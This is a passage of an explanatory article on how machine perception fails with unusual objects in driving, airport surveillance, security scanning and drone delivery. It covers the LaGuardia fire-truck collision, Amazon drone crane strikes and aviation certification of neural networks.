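The repairs for poles and gates seem to have held, but those for school buses and construction zones did not. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, though one would be plausible. An engineer can correct a pole's score once because a pole is solid wherever it stands, whereas a closure can be any mixture of cones, signs, flashing lights and weaving police cars, and the software has to infer from each new arrangement that it must stay out.

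The number of recalls doesn't reliably show whether the software is getting worse, because a larger fleet encounters rare situations more often. Waymo filed five of its eight recalls after November 2025, but the fleet covered by the recalls grew from 444 vehicles to 4,488 over the whole period.

The reports also arrive late. Waymo filed the recall over gates more than four months after it corrected every car, and the recall over hand signals more than six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the second delay partly to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle officers directing traffic. During those months, other companies and city officials could not learn from the crash.

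Some of these situations were expected. When Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called passing a stopped school bus an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of the company's engineering directors named construction and police activity among the differences. Both were among the reasons California banned the cars from its freeways a year later.

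## Recognition at airports: towers, runways and security checks

Driving software must tell from appearance alone whether something is a police car, a cone or a gate. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because airliners carry transponders, radios that send out the aircraft's identity. Engineers call tracking aircraft or vehicles by the signals they send "cooperative surveillance". It works only for objects with a working transponder, so airports still need radar, cameras and people to find a stray truck or a loose bolt.

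### How ASDE-X works

Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X) tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and shows them on screens in the control tower. If it predicts a collision, it warns the controllers with a sound and an on-screen message. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash*, 35 major American airports have such a system.

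One of its sensors is a radar, which picks up an echo from any large solid object but gets no identity with it. Transponders provide the identity, and ASDE-X can locate them in two ways. Some transponders broadcast a position from satellite navigation. For others, receivers around the airport record when the same signal arrives at each of them, a technique called multilateration. For two receivers A and B,

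distance to B − distance to A = c × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A),

where c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per millionth of a second. If the signal reaches A a millionth of a second before B, the aircraft is 300 metres nearer to A. This places it somewhere on a curve, and another pair of receivers gives a second curve that crosses the first at the aircraft's position.

The software then combines all these measurements into one track per object. A transponder makes this easy, because every signal from the same aircraft carries the same code. With radar alone, the software has to match the latest echoes to the previous ones, as a car's tracker does with its boxes.

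### The LaGuardia collision

On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet flying for Air Canada landed at LaGuardia Airport in New York and hit a fire engine that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people were injured, six of them seriously. The fire engine, call sign Truck 1, was the first of seven emergency vehicles heading to another airliner, and none of the seven had a transponder. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the timing of events to the second.

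| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:35:07 | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 11:35:47 | The convoy calls the tower, but another transmission drowns out the call |
| 11:36:51 | Red warning lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway; Truck 1 is standing 140 metres from the runway |
| 11:37:04 | The controller clears the convoy to cross; the jet is 40 metres up and 1,340 metres from the crossing point |
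| 11:37:07 | Truck 1 starts to move |
| 11:37:12 | The controller gives another aircraft an instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 11:37:17 | The jet touches down at 147 mph, 440 metres from the crossing point |
| 11:37:20 | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again; it is 30 metres from the runway, moving at 29 mph |
| 11:37:21 | The red lights go out |
| about 11:37:24 | The jet hits Truck 1 at about 104 mph |

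The March collision at LaGuardia began with human errors. The controller cleared the trucks onto a runway two minutes after clearing a jet to land on it. He was handling both the air and ground radio frequencies because the only other controller on duty was busy with the emergency. Truck 1's turret operator heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but did not realise whom the call was for until the truck was on the runway. In August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, wanted to dismiss two other controllers who had gone home early that night.

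ASDE-X should have caught the error but gave no alert. Its software lost track of real objects much as a machine vision system might, although it uses no cameras. The waiting trucks stood close together, and the radar detected them only intermittently, with their echoes repeatedly merging and separating. When the jet hit Truck 1, the display showed two radar targets for seven vehicles. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that neither target moved onto the runway in the replay. The FAA's technical centre concluded that the merging echoes had kept the system from forming "a track of high confidence". Without one, it could not predict that the truck and the jet would collide.

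A radar cannot separate objects that are closer together than its resolution. Three trucks standing nose to tail, for example, may produce one echo. When the first truck pulls away, the echo splits, and the software has to classify the moving part as a new vehicle, one it was already tracking, or noise. Each time Uber's software changed Herzberg's label at Tempe, it stopped using her earlier positions. Changes in the number of echoes had a similar effect at LaGuardia. The convoy was unusual only in the number and spacing of its vehicles.

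### What a transponder would have changed

ASDE-X was tracking the jet correctly, since it had switched on the red lights for the jet. It lacked tracks for the trucks, but the controller already knew about them because they had just asked him to cross. Transponders would therefore probably not have prevented the mistaken clearance, though they could have produced an earlier warning.

The system could not have given a warning much earlier, because Truck 1 was standing 140 metres from the runway, and so was not in conflict with the landing jet, until it moved at 11:37:07. According to AIN's account of the cockpit recording, the controller first told the truck to stop nine seconds before the recording ended, about eight seconds after the truck set off.

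Those eight seconds could still have mattered. Four seconds after setting off, the truck was moving at 11.5 mph and was 125 metres from the runway, with ample room to stop. When the controller repeated his call, the truck was 30 metres away and moving at 29 mph (13 metres per second). Braking at 5 m/s² would have taken about 17 metres, leaving the driver roughly one second to react. But ASDE-X alerts only the controller, who would still have had to make the crew understand that the call was for them. Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install earlier versions of the system, told CBS News that it is hard to say whether a transponder would have prevented the crash (*Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*).

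The red lights worked without detecting the trucks. They come on whenever an aircraft is approaching, whether or not anything is waiting to cross, so the system only has to track the aircraft, which has a transponder. The NTSB has not explained why Truck 1 drove on while the lights were red. The lights are designed to go out two or three seconds before the aircraft reaches the crossing. This is harmless if traffic is waiting behind the line, but Truck 1 was already at the runway's edge.

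In May 2025 the FAA recommended, but did not require, that airports with ASDE-X fit transmitters to their emergency vehicles, according to FOD News. The Port Authority, which runs New York's main airports, began testing the transmitters at Newark that December. After the NTSB's preliminary report, the Port Authority announced that it would fit them to fire engines and other vehicles at Newark, LaGuardia and Kennedy.

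The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. In mid-June 2026, its *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) listed only the preliminary report. Investigators said in March that they expected the final report in 12 to 24 months.

### Aircraft that were not there

A warning system needs high confidence before it gives a warning because it might otherwise respond to something that isn't there. *Surveillance Improvement Algorithms for Airport Surface Detection Equipment Model X (ASDE-X)* (Gertz and Grappel, 2007) describes tests at Dallas/Fort Worth airport, where a prototype of ASDE-X controlled red runway lights like those at LaGuardia. Some of the lights came on for aircraft that did not exist.

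Many of these false tracks came from reflections. A transponder signal that bounces off a terminal building travels further than a direct one and arrives late, so multilateration calculates the wrong position. In one case, an aircraft parked at its gate produced several false tracks, one of which was on a runway and switched on the lights there. In another, the calculated position jumped from the gate to the runway. The tracking software smoothed the jump into a gradual movement, which made the error harder to notice because the aircraft appeared to have taxied there.

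Transponders can also transmit the wrong identity. One faulty unit alternated between two codes that differed in a single digit, so the system tracked the aircraft as two. When one code stopped arriving, the software treated the second aircraft as stopped at its last position, on the runway, and kept the lights on.

Gertz and Grappel's remedy was to learn which receivers normally pick up aircraft from each part of the airport. They divided the airport into squares 30 metres wide and collected data for 44 days. Each new report then received a penalty:

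penalty = 2 × (unexpected receivers) + (missing receivers).

A receiver is unexpected if it picks up fewer than 15% of signals from that square, and missing if it normally picks up at least 80% but did not contribute this time. If a report places an aircraft on a runway using signals from two unexpected receivers, and one receiver is missing, the penalty is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By default, the software rejected a track when its average penalty reached 2, although other evidence could override this. For example, it accepted anything moving faster than 60 knots, because reflections mostly come from aircraft near the gates.

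On a sample day, the software classified about 200,000 of 4 million reports (5%) as false. Because this count comes from the software itself, it doesn't show how many real reports were among those discarded. Gertz and Grappel wrote that they had not yet seen the software lose a real track in the areas that mattered for the lights, and that the earlier false activations disappeared when they ran the same data through the new software.

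Controllers and pilots stop trusting a warning light that comes on when there is no danger, so engineers have good reason to require solid evidence before the system gives a warning. At LaGuardia, a similar requirement kept the system from warning about a real truck. The Dallas/Fort Worth prototype is old and used different sensors from LaGuardia's system, so the two are comparable only in the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards.

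### Digital towers

A digital tower replaces or supplements the view from an airport's control tower with live video. Its software can draw frames around moving aircraft and vehicles without relying on transponders, but it has to select which moving objects to frame. If it filled the screen with frames around clouds, the display would be worse than one without frames.

Distant aircraft are the hardest to recognise because they can cover too few pixels to show the wings, tail or other shape that an image classifier needs. A regional jet with a wingspan of 23 metres, seen from 18.5 kilometres (10 nautical miles), covers about 0.07° of the view. If the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60°, the wings are about two pixels wide. At 3.7 kilometres, they are still only about 11 pixels wide.

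Simpler software can find the dot by comparing successive video frames, but it finds birds and the edges of clouds as well. It can also miss an aircraft that is flying straight at the camera, because the dot barely moves. Controllers manage better because they know where aircraft should be and how they behave. At Sendai airport in Japan, Inoue, Brown and Kanno (2025), in *Effectiveness of Knowledge Models for Visual Object Detection*, turned this knowledge into six rules:

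- Area: the dot first appears in a part of the sky where arriving aircraft appear.
- Continuity: it stays in view from frame to frame for a certain time.
- Flight path: it follows one of the airport's usual routes.
- Size: it is about as large as an aircraft would look in that part of the sky.
- Amount of movement: it crosses the picture at a speed that fits an aircraft.
- Direction: it moves the way arriving aircraft move in that area.

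The researchers tested the rules on ten arrivals in which the simpler software had followed clouds. In six, the rules removed the clouds and the software followed the aircraft, detecting it at 10 nautical miles or more. In three, the software briefly followed a cloud and then rejected it. In the last, an airliner passed so close to a cloud in the picture that the two merged into one patch of pixels, and the software classified the whole patch as cloud. The trucks at LaGuardia merged on radar in much the same way.

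Ten cases show that the idea can work, but they are too few to show how often it does. All the errors involved clouds, so the experiment does not show how well the rules reject birds. It also covered only one runway in one landing direction. Inoue and colleagues say the rules need more work before practical use. One advantage of the rules is that an engineer can read them and see why the software rejected something, which is much harder with a trained network.

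### A balloon over Sendai: a thought experiment

The six rules describe a normal arrival, so they should work less well for an unusual aircraft. Suppose a hot-air balloon 18 metres wide drifts over the airport and into the approach path. The wind is from the west at 5 metres per second, and airliners are arriving from the east, over the sea.

| Rule | Does the balloon pass? |
|---|---|
| Area | Probably not, since it comes from inland and not from where airliners first appear |
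| Continuity | Yes, it stays in view for many minutes |
| Flight path | No, it goes where the wind takes it |
| Size | Possibly, since it is nearly as wide as a regional jet |
| Amount of movement | No where airliners cross the picture, but possibly on the final approach, where they barely move across it either |
| Direction | No, since aircraft land into the wind and the balloon drifts with it |

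The software would probably discard the balloon at the first rule. If engineers relaxed that rule, the balloon's flight path and direction would still exclude it, because it drifts with the wind. Clouds would be excluded for the same reasons, so these rules would not distinguish a balloon in an airliner's path from a cloud.

Inoue and colleagues designed the rules to find arriving aircraft, not every hazard to them. The balloon would still be visible in the video, but a controller who relies on the frames may look less carefully at parts of the sky without them. The system could use another colour to frame anything that stays in the approach path for, say, 30 seconds without passing the other rules. Some clouds would then be framed again, and the airport would have to decide how many it could tolerate.

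### Debris on the runway

The FAA defines runway debris as any object in an inappropriate place at an airport that could injure people or damage aircraft. No list of objects could cover it, because even a bolt stored in a hangar becomes debris if it ends up on a runway. Most airports still rely on people to look for debris. A 2015 FAA report estimated that debris costs the industry more than $60 million a year, based on one major airline's average cost of $15,000 per aircraft.

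In *Small Unmanned Aircraft-Based Foreign Object Debris Detection on Airport Surfaces* (2024), written for the FAA, Shaffer, Hall and colleagues tested whether small drones could search for debris. They photographed clean pavement and used the pictures to train FastFlow, a program that learns what normal pavement looks like and flags anything that differs. It doesn't need labeled examples of debris such as bolts or golf balls. They developed the method at Cape May County Airport in New Jersey and tested it at Atlantic City International Airport.

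The drones found 96% of the test objects that the FAA specifies for such equipment. They did better with their cameras pointed straight down than at an angle, and when they flew low enough for each pixel to cover 0.2 centimetres of pavement. At that scale, a golf ball is about 21 pixels wide, which gives the program far more pixels to analyse than the Sendai cameras capture of a distant jet.

The program also flagged too much clean pavement. Normal runways have tyre marks, cracks, paint and patches, and a new crack differs from what such a program has learned, just as a bolt does. If each picture covers 100 square metres, one sweep of a 90,000-square-metre runway takes at least 900 pictures. If the program wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to check at least nine places on a runway that may be clean. Shaffer and colleagues list false alarms as the first thing to improve, followed by slow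 processing. The method also still needs to work in poor light and bad weather, when people find debris hard to see too.

The FAA's *Mitigating Airport Risks from Foreign Object Debris* describes evaluations at four American airports of four types of automated system, other than drones, for detecting debris. These systems used cameras, radar, sensors along the runway edge and sensors on airport vehicles.

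### The parked jet

Parked aircraft are common at airfields, but cars rarely encounter them. In April 2022 a Tesla ran into a Cirrus Vision Jet, a small private jet, at Felts Field in Spokane, Washington. The Tesla's owner was using Smart Summon, which brings the empty car slowly to its owner while they hold down a button on a phone. A security-camera video that spread on Reddit shows the car hitting the jet's tail and continuing to push, turning the aircraft on its wheels.

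The video does not show what the software detected. The software may not have recognized the jet, since the common driving datasets have no label for aircraft, but the car did not need to identify the jet to stop for it. Another possible explanation is the jet's shape, because its tail sticks out above empty ground and a system that mainly checks the ground for obstacles could find the space underneath clear. Neither explains why the car kept pushing after contact.

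Cooperative surveillance would not have helped, because pilots normally switch off the transponder when they park and the car had no receiver for its signal. The owner was responsible for watching the car and could have stopped it by releasing the button.

### The balloon at El Paso

In February 2026, news organisations reported that American officials had mistaken a party balloon for a drone and shot it down with a laser near El Paso, Texas. The FAA then closed the airspace over the city. The public evidence does not show that a machine identified the object.

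The official and unofficial accounts conflict. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had dealt with an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone. According to Michigan Public (2026), an unnamed official told NPR that Customs and Border Protection had shot down a suspected drone with the Pentagon's permission, and that it now appeared to have been a mylar balloon. Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* also quotes an official about the balloon but attributes the shot to the military. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the balloon story rested on unnamed sources. Several news organisations found such sources independently, so the story is probably true, but the government has not confirmed it.

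Accounts suggest that people made the identification. Democracy Now!'s *FAA Closed El Paso Airspace After CBP Fired Anti-Drone Laser* (2026), citing The New York Times, says that immigration officials thought they were aiming at a cartel's drone. None of these reports mentions a specific sensor or program. Mylar balloons have a thin metal coating that reflects radar well, so radar may have contributed to the mistake, but this is a guess.

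ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) attributes the closure to a dispute between agencies over the laser's use days earlier, so the mistake was not the only cause. The FAA would have had the same reason to worry about a laser near an airport if the target had been a real drone.

### The turtle and the rifle

The best-known misrecognition that people connect with airport security is of a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle, though it did not happen at an airport. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed the turtle for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The classifier, Inception-v3, also mislabelled Alcorn and colleagues' rotated fire engines, but Athalye and colleagues designed the turtle to be mislabelled even when it was rotated.

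They achieved this by adjusting the colours on the turtle's shell. A pattern that fools a classifier in one picture usually stops working when the camera moves, so they searched for one that maximised

average over views v of log P(rifle | v),

where each view has a different angle, distance or lighting, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to "rifle". They also limited how far the pattern could differ from a normal turtle's. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle from various viewpoints, Inception-v3 chose "rifle" in 82, another wrong label in 16, and a turtle in two. People still see a turtle.

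The experiment showed that someone with full knowledge of a classifier can make a solid object that the classifier misidentifies from most directions. It did not show that the turtle would set off an alarm at an airport. Inception-v3 works on ordinary colour photographs, whereas a baggage scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through an object, so the colours on the shell would make almost no difference. The X-ray image would show a small piece of plastic in the shape of a turtle, and a security officer could look at it.

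A smuggler would also need the opposite error, a rifle that passes as a turtle. The same method could in principle produce that error in a camera-based system. For X-rays, an attacker would have to change the materials or shapes in the bag rather than the paint. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) did this with printed pieces of metal that, when placed in luggage, hid prohibited items from detection software. That result is more relevant to security checks than the turtle, although a suspicious lump of metal may lead an officer to open the bag.

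### False alarms at the scanner

In daily use, security scanners much more often react to something harmless. Body scanners use radio waves to find objects under clothing, and software marks the places on the body that an officer should check. Because the software does not have to name the object, anything out of the ordinary can set it off, a weakness it shares with the drone program on clean pavement.

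German police tested body scanners at Hamburg airport in 2010 and 2011. As ProPublica reported in *Sweating Bullets* (2011), the false-alarm rate was 54%, so about half of passengers had a pat-down that found nothing. Folds in clothing and sweat were among the causes. Germany postponed wider use of the scanners. The machines and their software have changed since, so the figure does not describe today's scanners, but few official measurements are public, partly because governments keep them secret.

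At that rate, an alarm is very weak evidence of a weapon. If one passenger in 100,000 carries a weapon and the scanner never misses one, officers would search about 54,000 unarmed passengers for each armed one. An airport can operate like this, though slowly, because a false alarm delays a passenger by only a minute or so.

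## Cameras on aircraft and drones, and how aviation approves them

Manufacturers want to use cameras to find runways, spot other aircraft and steer delivery drones around obstacles. If a camera system misidentifies a road as a runway or misses a crane during flight, a pilot or another system has only seconds to correct the error. Regulators are still deciding what evidence they need before they allow machine-learning software to do these jobs.

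### Finding a runway

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, mostly by following radio beams from transmitters beside the runway. Many small airports have no such transmitters, and jamming can block satellite navigation. A camera needs no equipment on the ground. In 2020 Airbus completed a project in which an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed with the help of image recognition.

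In one common design, a network marks the corners of the runway in each image and ordinary geometry does the rest. If a database gives the runway's real width, then

distance = f × real width ÷ width in the image,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway that is 45 metres wide and looks 30 pixels wide is 3,000 metres away. But if the camera is pointing at a neighbouring runway only 30 metres wide, the true distance is 2,000 metres. The system therefore has to know which runway it has found.

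A straight road or a taxiway can look much like a runway, and trained pilots confuse them too. One night in July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting and came within about 20 metres of the ground before climbing away. A parallel runway was closed and unlit, so the pilots mistook their assigned runway for the closed one and the taxiway for their assigned runway.

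A closed runway may be harder for a camera system to interpret than a road. It has the right shape, markings and number, and often only a large cross at each end shows that it is closed. A network that labels it "runway" is correct but incomplete, like a car's detector that labels a traffic officer "pedestrian". Pilots normally learn of closures from published notices before they take off, and an automatic system would need that information too.

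### Seeing other aircraft

Aircraft that broadcast their position are easy to avoid, but gliders, balloons and some light aircraft send no signal, so pilots look out of the window for them. A drone has nobody on board to do that, so it has to detect them with cameras.

ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) gives the top cruising speed of Amazon's current drone model as 73 mph. If a drone at that speed and a light aircraft at 120 mph are flying straight towards each other and are 2 kilometres apart, they will meet in 23 seconds. At that distance, the aircraft's 11-metre wingspan is about 20 pixels wide in the image from a drone camera that spreads 3,840 pixels over 60°.

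As with the cameras at Sendai, movement in the image helps little, because an aircraft on a collision course barely moves across it, and aircraft that cross it quickly will usually miss.

Movement can be more useful to cameras on the ground than to those on drones, because from a drone the whole background moves too. Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Distributed Multi-Hazard Monitoring System for High-Density BVLOS Operations* describes a network of ground cameras that distinguishes drones, birds and aircraft only by how they move. This method needs little training data, but it could fail on a balloon, as the rules at Sendai would.

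Amazon told the FAA that its Prime Air delivery drones could avoid aeroplanes, helicopters and balloons, according to Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. Amazon says it tests this by flying real aeroplanes and helicopters at the drone. In a meeting recorded by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, Amazon described camera-based onboard avoidance as the last of three layers of protection, after studying what normally flies in the area and listening for aircraft that broadcast their position. A stray balloon can pass through both earlier layers because nobody planned its flight and it sends no signal, which leaves the cameras as the only protection.

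### The crane at Tolleson

Amazon's MK30 drone carries parcels of up to five pounds and flies below 400 feet. Before each flight, planning software draws a route around buildings, bridges, power lines and other obstacles it has on record. Amazon says the cameras look for things missing from satellite images, such as trampolines and clotheslines, as the drone descends to deliver, and watch for other aircraft during the rest of the flight.

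A crane that went up that morning fits neither description. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same one in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's record of the incident, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and its companion for the second drone, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), gives these times:

| Time (am) | Event |
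|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at the site |
| about 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves on a route planned at about 200 feet |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop at about 200 feet, 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves on a similar route |
| 9:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
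| 9:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

Both drones were badly damaged and a battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so the crane had stood for almost two hours without anyone at the company recording it.

The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. Either way, the planned route left almost no margin above the crane. US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA of structures taller than 200 feet, so a crane of this height away from an airport would probably not have appeared in official records either.

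Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says it is unclear whether the second drone descended before or after it hit the crane. The drone lost about 145 feet in four seconds. Free fall over that distance would take three seconds, so the drone looks more likely to have fallen after hitting the crane than to have descended to avoid it.

The NTSB's record gives the drones' positions and heights but not what their cameras registered, and it names no probable cause. The drones may have missed the boom, detected it too late, or detected it but had no instruction to avoid it. Amazon says it put up a crane in the MK30's path during testing. Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* described an earlier model that used several cameras together to detect fixed objects, such as chimneys, on the way to a delivery. Yet after the collisions, Amazon said that neither the drones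 nor their technology was at fault, and it added visual inspections for cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. That statement makes most sense if Amazon relied on its maps and ground crews to keep fixed obstacles off the route, because if the cameras were supposed to detect the crane, something in the technology failed.

Cameras also have difficulty with a crane's boom. If a drone measures distance by comparing images from two cameras 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a boom 100 metres away shifts by only 3 pixels between the images. An error of up to half a pixel could then give a distance anywhere from 86 to 120 metres. Many booms are lattices of identical struts, so the software can also match a strut in one image with its neighbour in the other. The first drone averaged at least 45 mph,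 so it would have covered those 100 metres in about five seconds at most.

Cables are even harder to detect, because at 50 metres a cable 2 centimetres thick is less than half a pixel wide in the same camera. If the cable runs horizontally, two cameras side by side cannot measure its distance even when it shows up clearly, because every point along it looks the same and the software cannot tell which points to match. Ryan, in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, reported that an MK30 touched a cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reported that another hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit a year later, and that federal regulators opened an investigation. Nobody has published what the cameras registered in either case.

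The second crane strike could have been prevented without better vision. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, so a rule that closes a route whenever a drone on it disappears would have kept the second one on the ground, regardless of what the first had hit.

### What approval requires

Aviation has strict methods for approving ordinary software. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace every piece of code to one of those requirements, and test it. This approach does not work for a neural network because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

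The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked out a substitute with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing camera systems for aircraft and so had a commercial interest in a route to approval. Their *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) uses a runway detector as its main example, and a second report in 2021 covered detecting other aircraft. The basic idea is to apply the old discipline to the data and training as well as the code.

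The work starts with the operational design domain. For a runway detector, this might be paved runways at least 20 metres wide, in daylight, with visibility of 5 kilometres or more, seen from a normal approach path. Each condition needs a range that someone can check. The engineers also have to decide whether to include closed runways, which are marked with crosses. If they do, the network has to learn to recognise the crosses. Otherwise, something other than the network must keep the aircraft from approaching a closed runway.

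Next, the engineers show that the training data cover this domain. Suppose they list six conditions, such as distance, sun angle and runway surface, and divide each into five ranges. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would total about 1.6 million. Engineers may use simulated images for the rare combinations, but then they have to show that the simulation is realistic enough.

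This step exposes gaps that would go unnoticed in a large, haphazard collection, but only in the conditions that somebody listed. For unusual objects, this is the method's weakest point. If "vehicles parked on the runway" is not among the six conditions, the data can cover every combination without including a single parked truck.

The engineers then test the trained network on data kept out of training. Holding back whole airports is better than splitting the images at random. A random split can put one image in the training set and another, taken a tenth of a second later and nearly identical, in the test set, so a network that memorised the first will do well on the second. A separate team should also choose the test data, so that cases the developers overlooked are not also missing from the test.

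Once the aircraft is in service, a monitor checks that the inputs still belong to the domain. Some checks are simple, such as whether it is daylight and whether the aircraft is near a listed airport. Checking whether an image is out-of-distribution is much harder.

Finally, the aircraft needs a fallback that works without the network. During a landing, it can climb away along a stored path using conventional navigation, if it starts early enough. The MK30 has a separate computer that monitors its main flight control program and can hand over to a backup controller, which flies the drone home. This protects against faults in the flight control program, but it may not help when the cameras miss an obstacle, because a drone flying steadily along its route towards a crane shows no sign of a fault.

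The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also distinguishes between learned and learning systems. A learned system stops changing before it enters service, so the version in use is the same one that was tested. Earlier test results may not apply to a learning system, because it keeps adjusting itself in use, so the steps above make sense only for learned systems.

### One error in a hundred, one failure in a billion hours

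Regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A runway detector that is wrong in one image in a hundred would, on its own, exceed that limit by a factor of ten million, assuming that the aircraft makes one landing per flight hour and that landing in the wrong place is always catastrophic.

Repeated images seem to close the gap at once. If the camera takes ten images a second and the system acts only when five in a row agree, all five must be wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability is

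0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. Half a second of video appears to beat the target by a factor of ten.

But the errors are not independent. Low sun that spoils one image will spoil the next twenty, and a road that resembles a runway will go on resembling one all the way down. Let q be the share of approaches on which some odd object defeats every image. The probability of error is then roughly

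q + 0.01⁵.

If q is one in 10,000, the answer is one in 10,000, and a hundred more images would not change it.

An independent sensor helps with many such objects. For example, satellite navigation and a map would show that the aircraft is over a road. If this check misses the error once in 10,000 times, the combined probability falls to one in 100 million, which is still ten times too high. Adding a fallback that works 99 times out of 100 lowers it to one in ten billion, and the system meets the target. The fallback could be a pilot or a separate warning system that uses other data and can order a climb.

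This safeguard fails when the runway is closed but the map is outdated. The camera detects a runway, and satellite navigation and the map match that detection, so there is no disagreement to trigger the fallback.

| Safeguards in place | Independent image errors only | A road fools every image on 1 approach in 10,000 | A closed runway, open on the map, on 1 approach in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
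| Five images in a row | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| And a position check | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| And a fallback | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |

In the last column, the finished system misses the target by a factor of 100,000, although it has the same parts as in the column beside it. A current list of closures would fix this case. In general, though, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail for different reasons, and an engineer can check that only for objects somebody has thought of. The value of q is also a guess. A detector's average error rate is almost no help in estimating it, because unusual objects cause only about 1% of the wrong images in this example.

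Identical systems can fail from the same cause. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones on test flights in Oregon fell from more than 200 feet within minutes of each other. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reported that rain had disturbed the readings of their height sensors, which used lidar rather than cameras, and that the software shut off the propellers because it registered that the drones had landed. Similarly, if a vision system misreads a road in one image, it can make the same mistake in a second.

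### Rules still in draft

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general rules on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out what developers would have to show, but it does not yet apply those requirements to particular kinds of aircraft or equipment. EASA planned to do that in a second proposal in 2026, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented the first document as a proposal. EASA said its more detailed guidance was also in draft, with comments due by 12 August 2026.

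Engineers are also waiting for a technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which is meant to describe how to develop a machine-learned component and what records to keep. The European standards body EUROCAE and SAE International began work on it in 2019, and it was still a draft when EASA published its proposal.

Drone companies in the United States have been flying under individual permissions. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* for Detroit shows that Amazon operates under an exemption and an air carrier certificate, and had to have its permissions amended to add the area. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, which would require operators to detect and avoid other aircraft in higher-risk places, including populated areas. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*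 (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet issued the final rule when the Detroit drone crashed.

### The price of a narrow domain

The surest way to meet a demanding target is to limit operations to places with few unusual objects. Amazon's British trial is tightly restricted in this way. The company asked for a reserved block of airspace around Darlington in which aircraft must carry transponders, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority planned to use the trial to test ways of detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Amazon also dropped its original plan to fly several drones at once. If another aircraft enters the area while the drone is at its base, the drone may not take off until the area is clear. Under these restrictions, most of the unusual objects that the cameras might fail to recognise are not supposed to be in the airspace.

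Reserving airspace does not remove obstacles on the ground. The trial still had an accident in July 2026, when a drone crashed into a garden in Darlington while attempting a delivery, according to Fortune's *Amazon isn't giving up on Jeff Bezos' drone deliveries dream*.

A company may spend years proving a system for a few airports or one town, and then have to produce new evidence for the next airport or town. Delay can also lead to deaths. A runway detector that is occasionally wrong could still warn a tired crew that they are lined up with a taxiway, but crews can't use it until it is approved.

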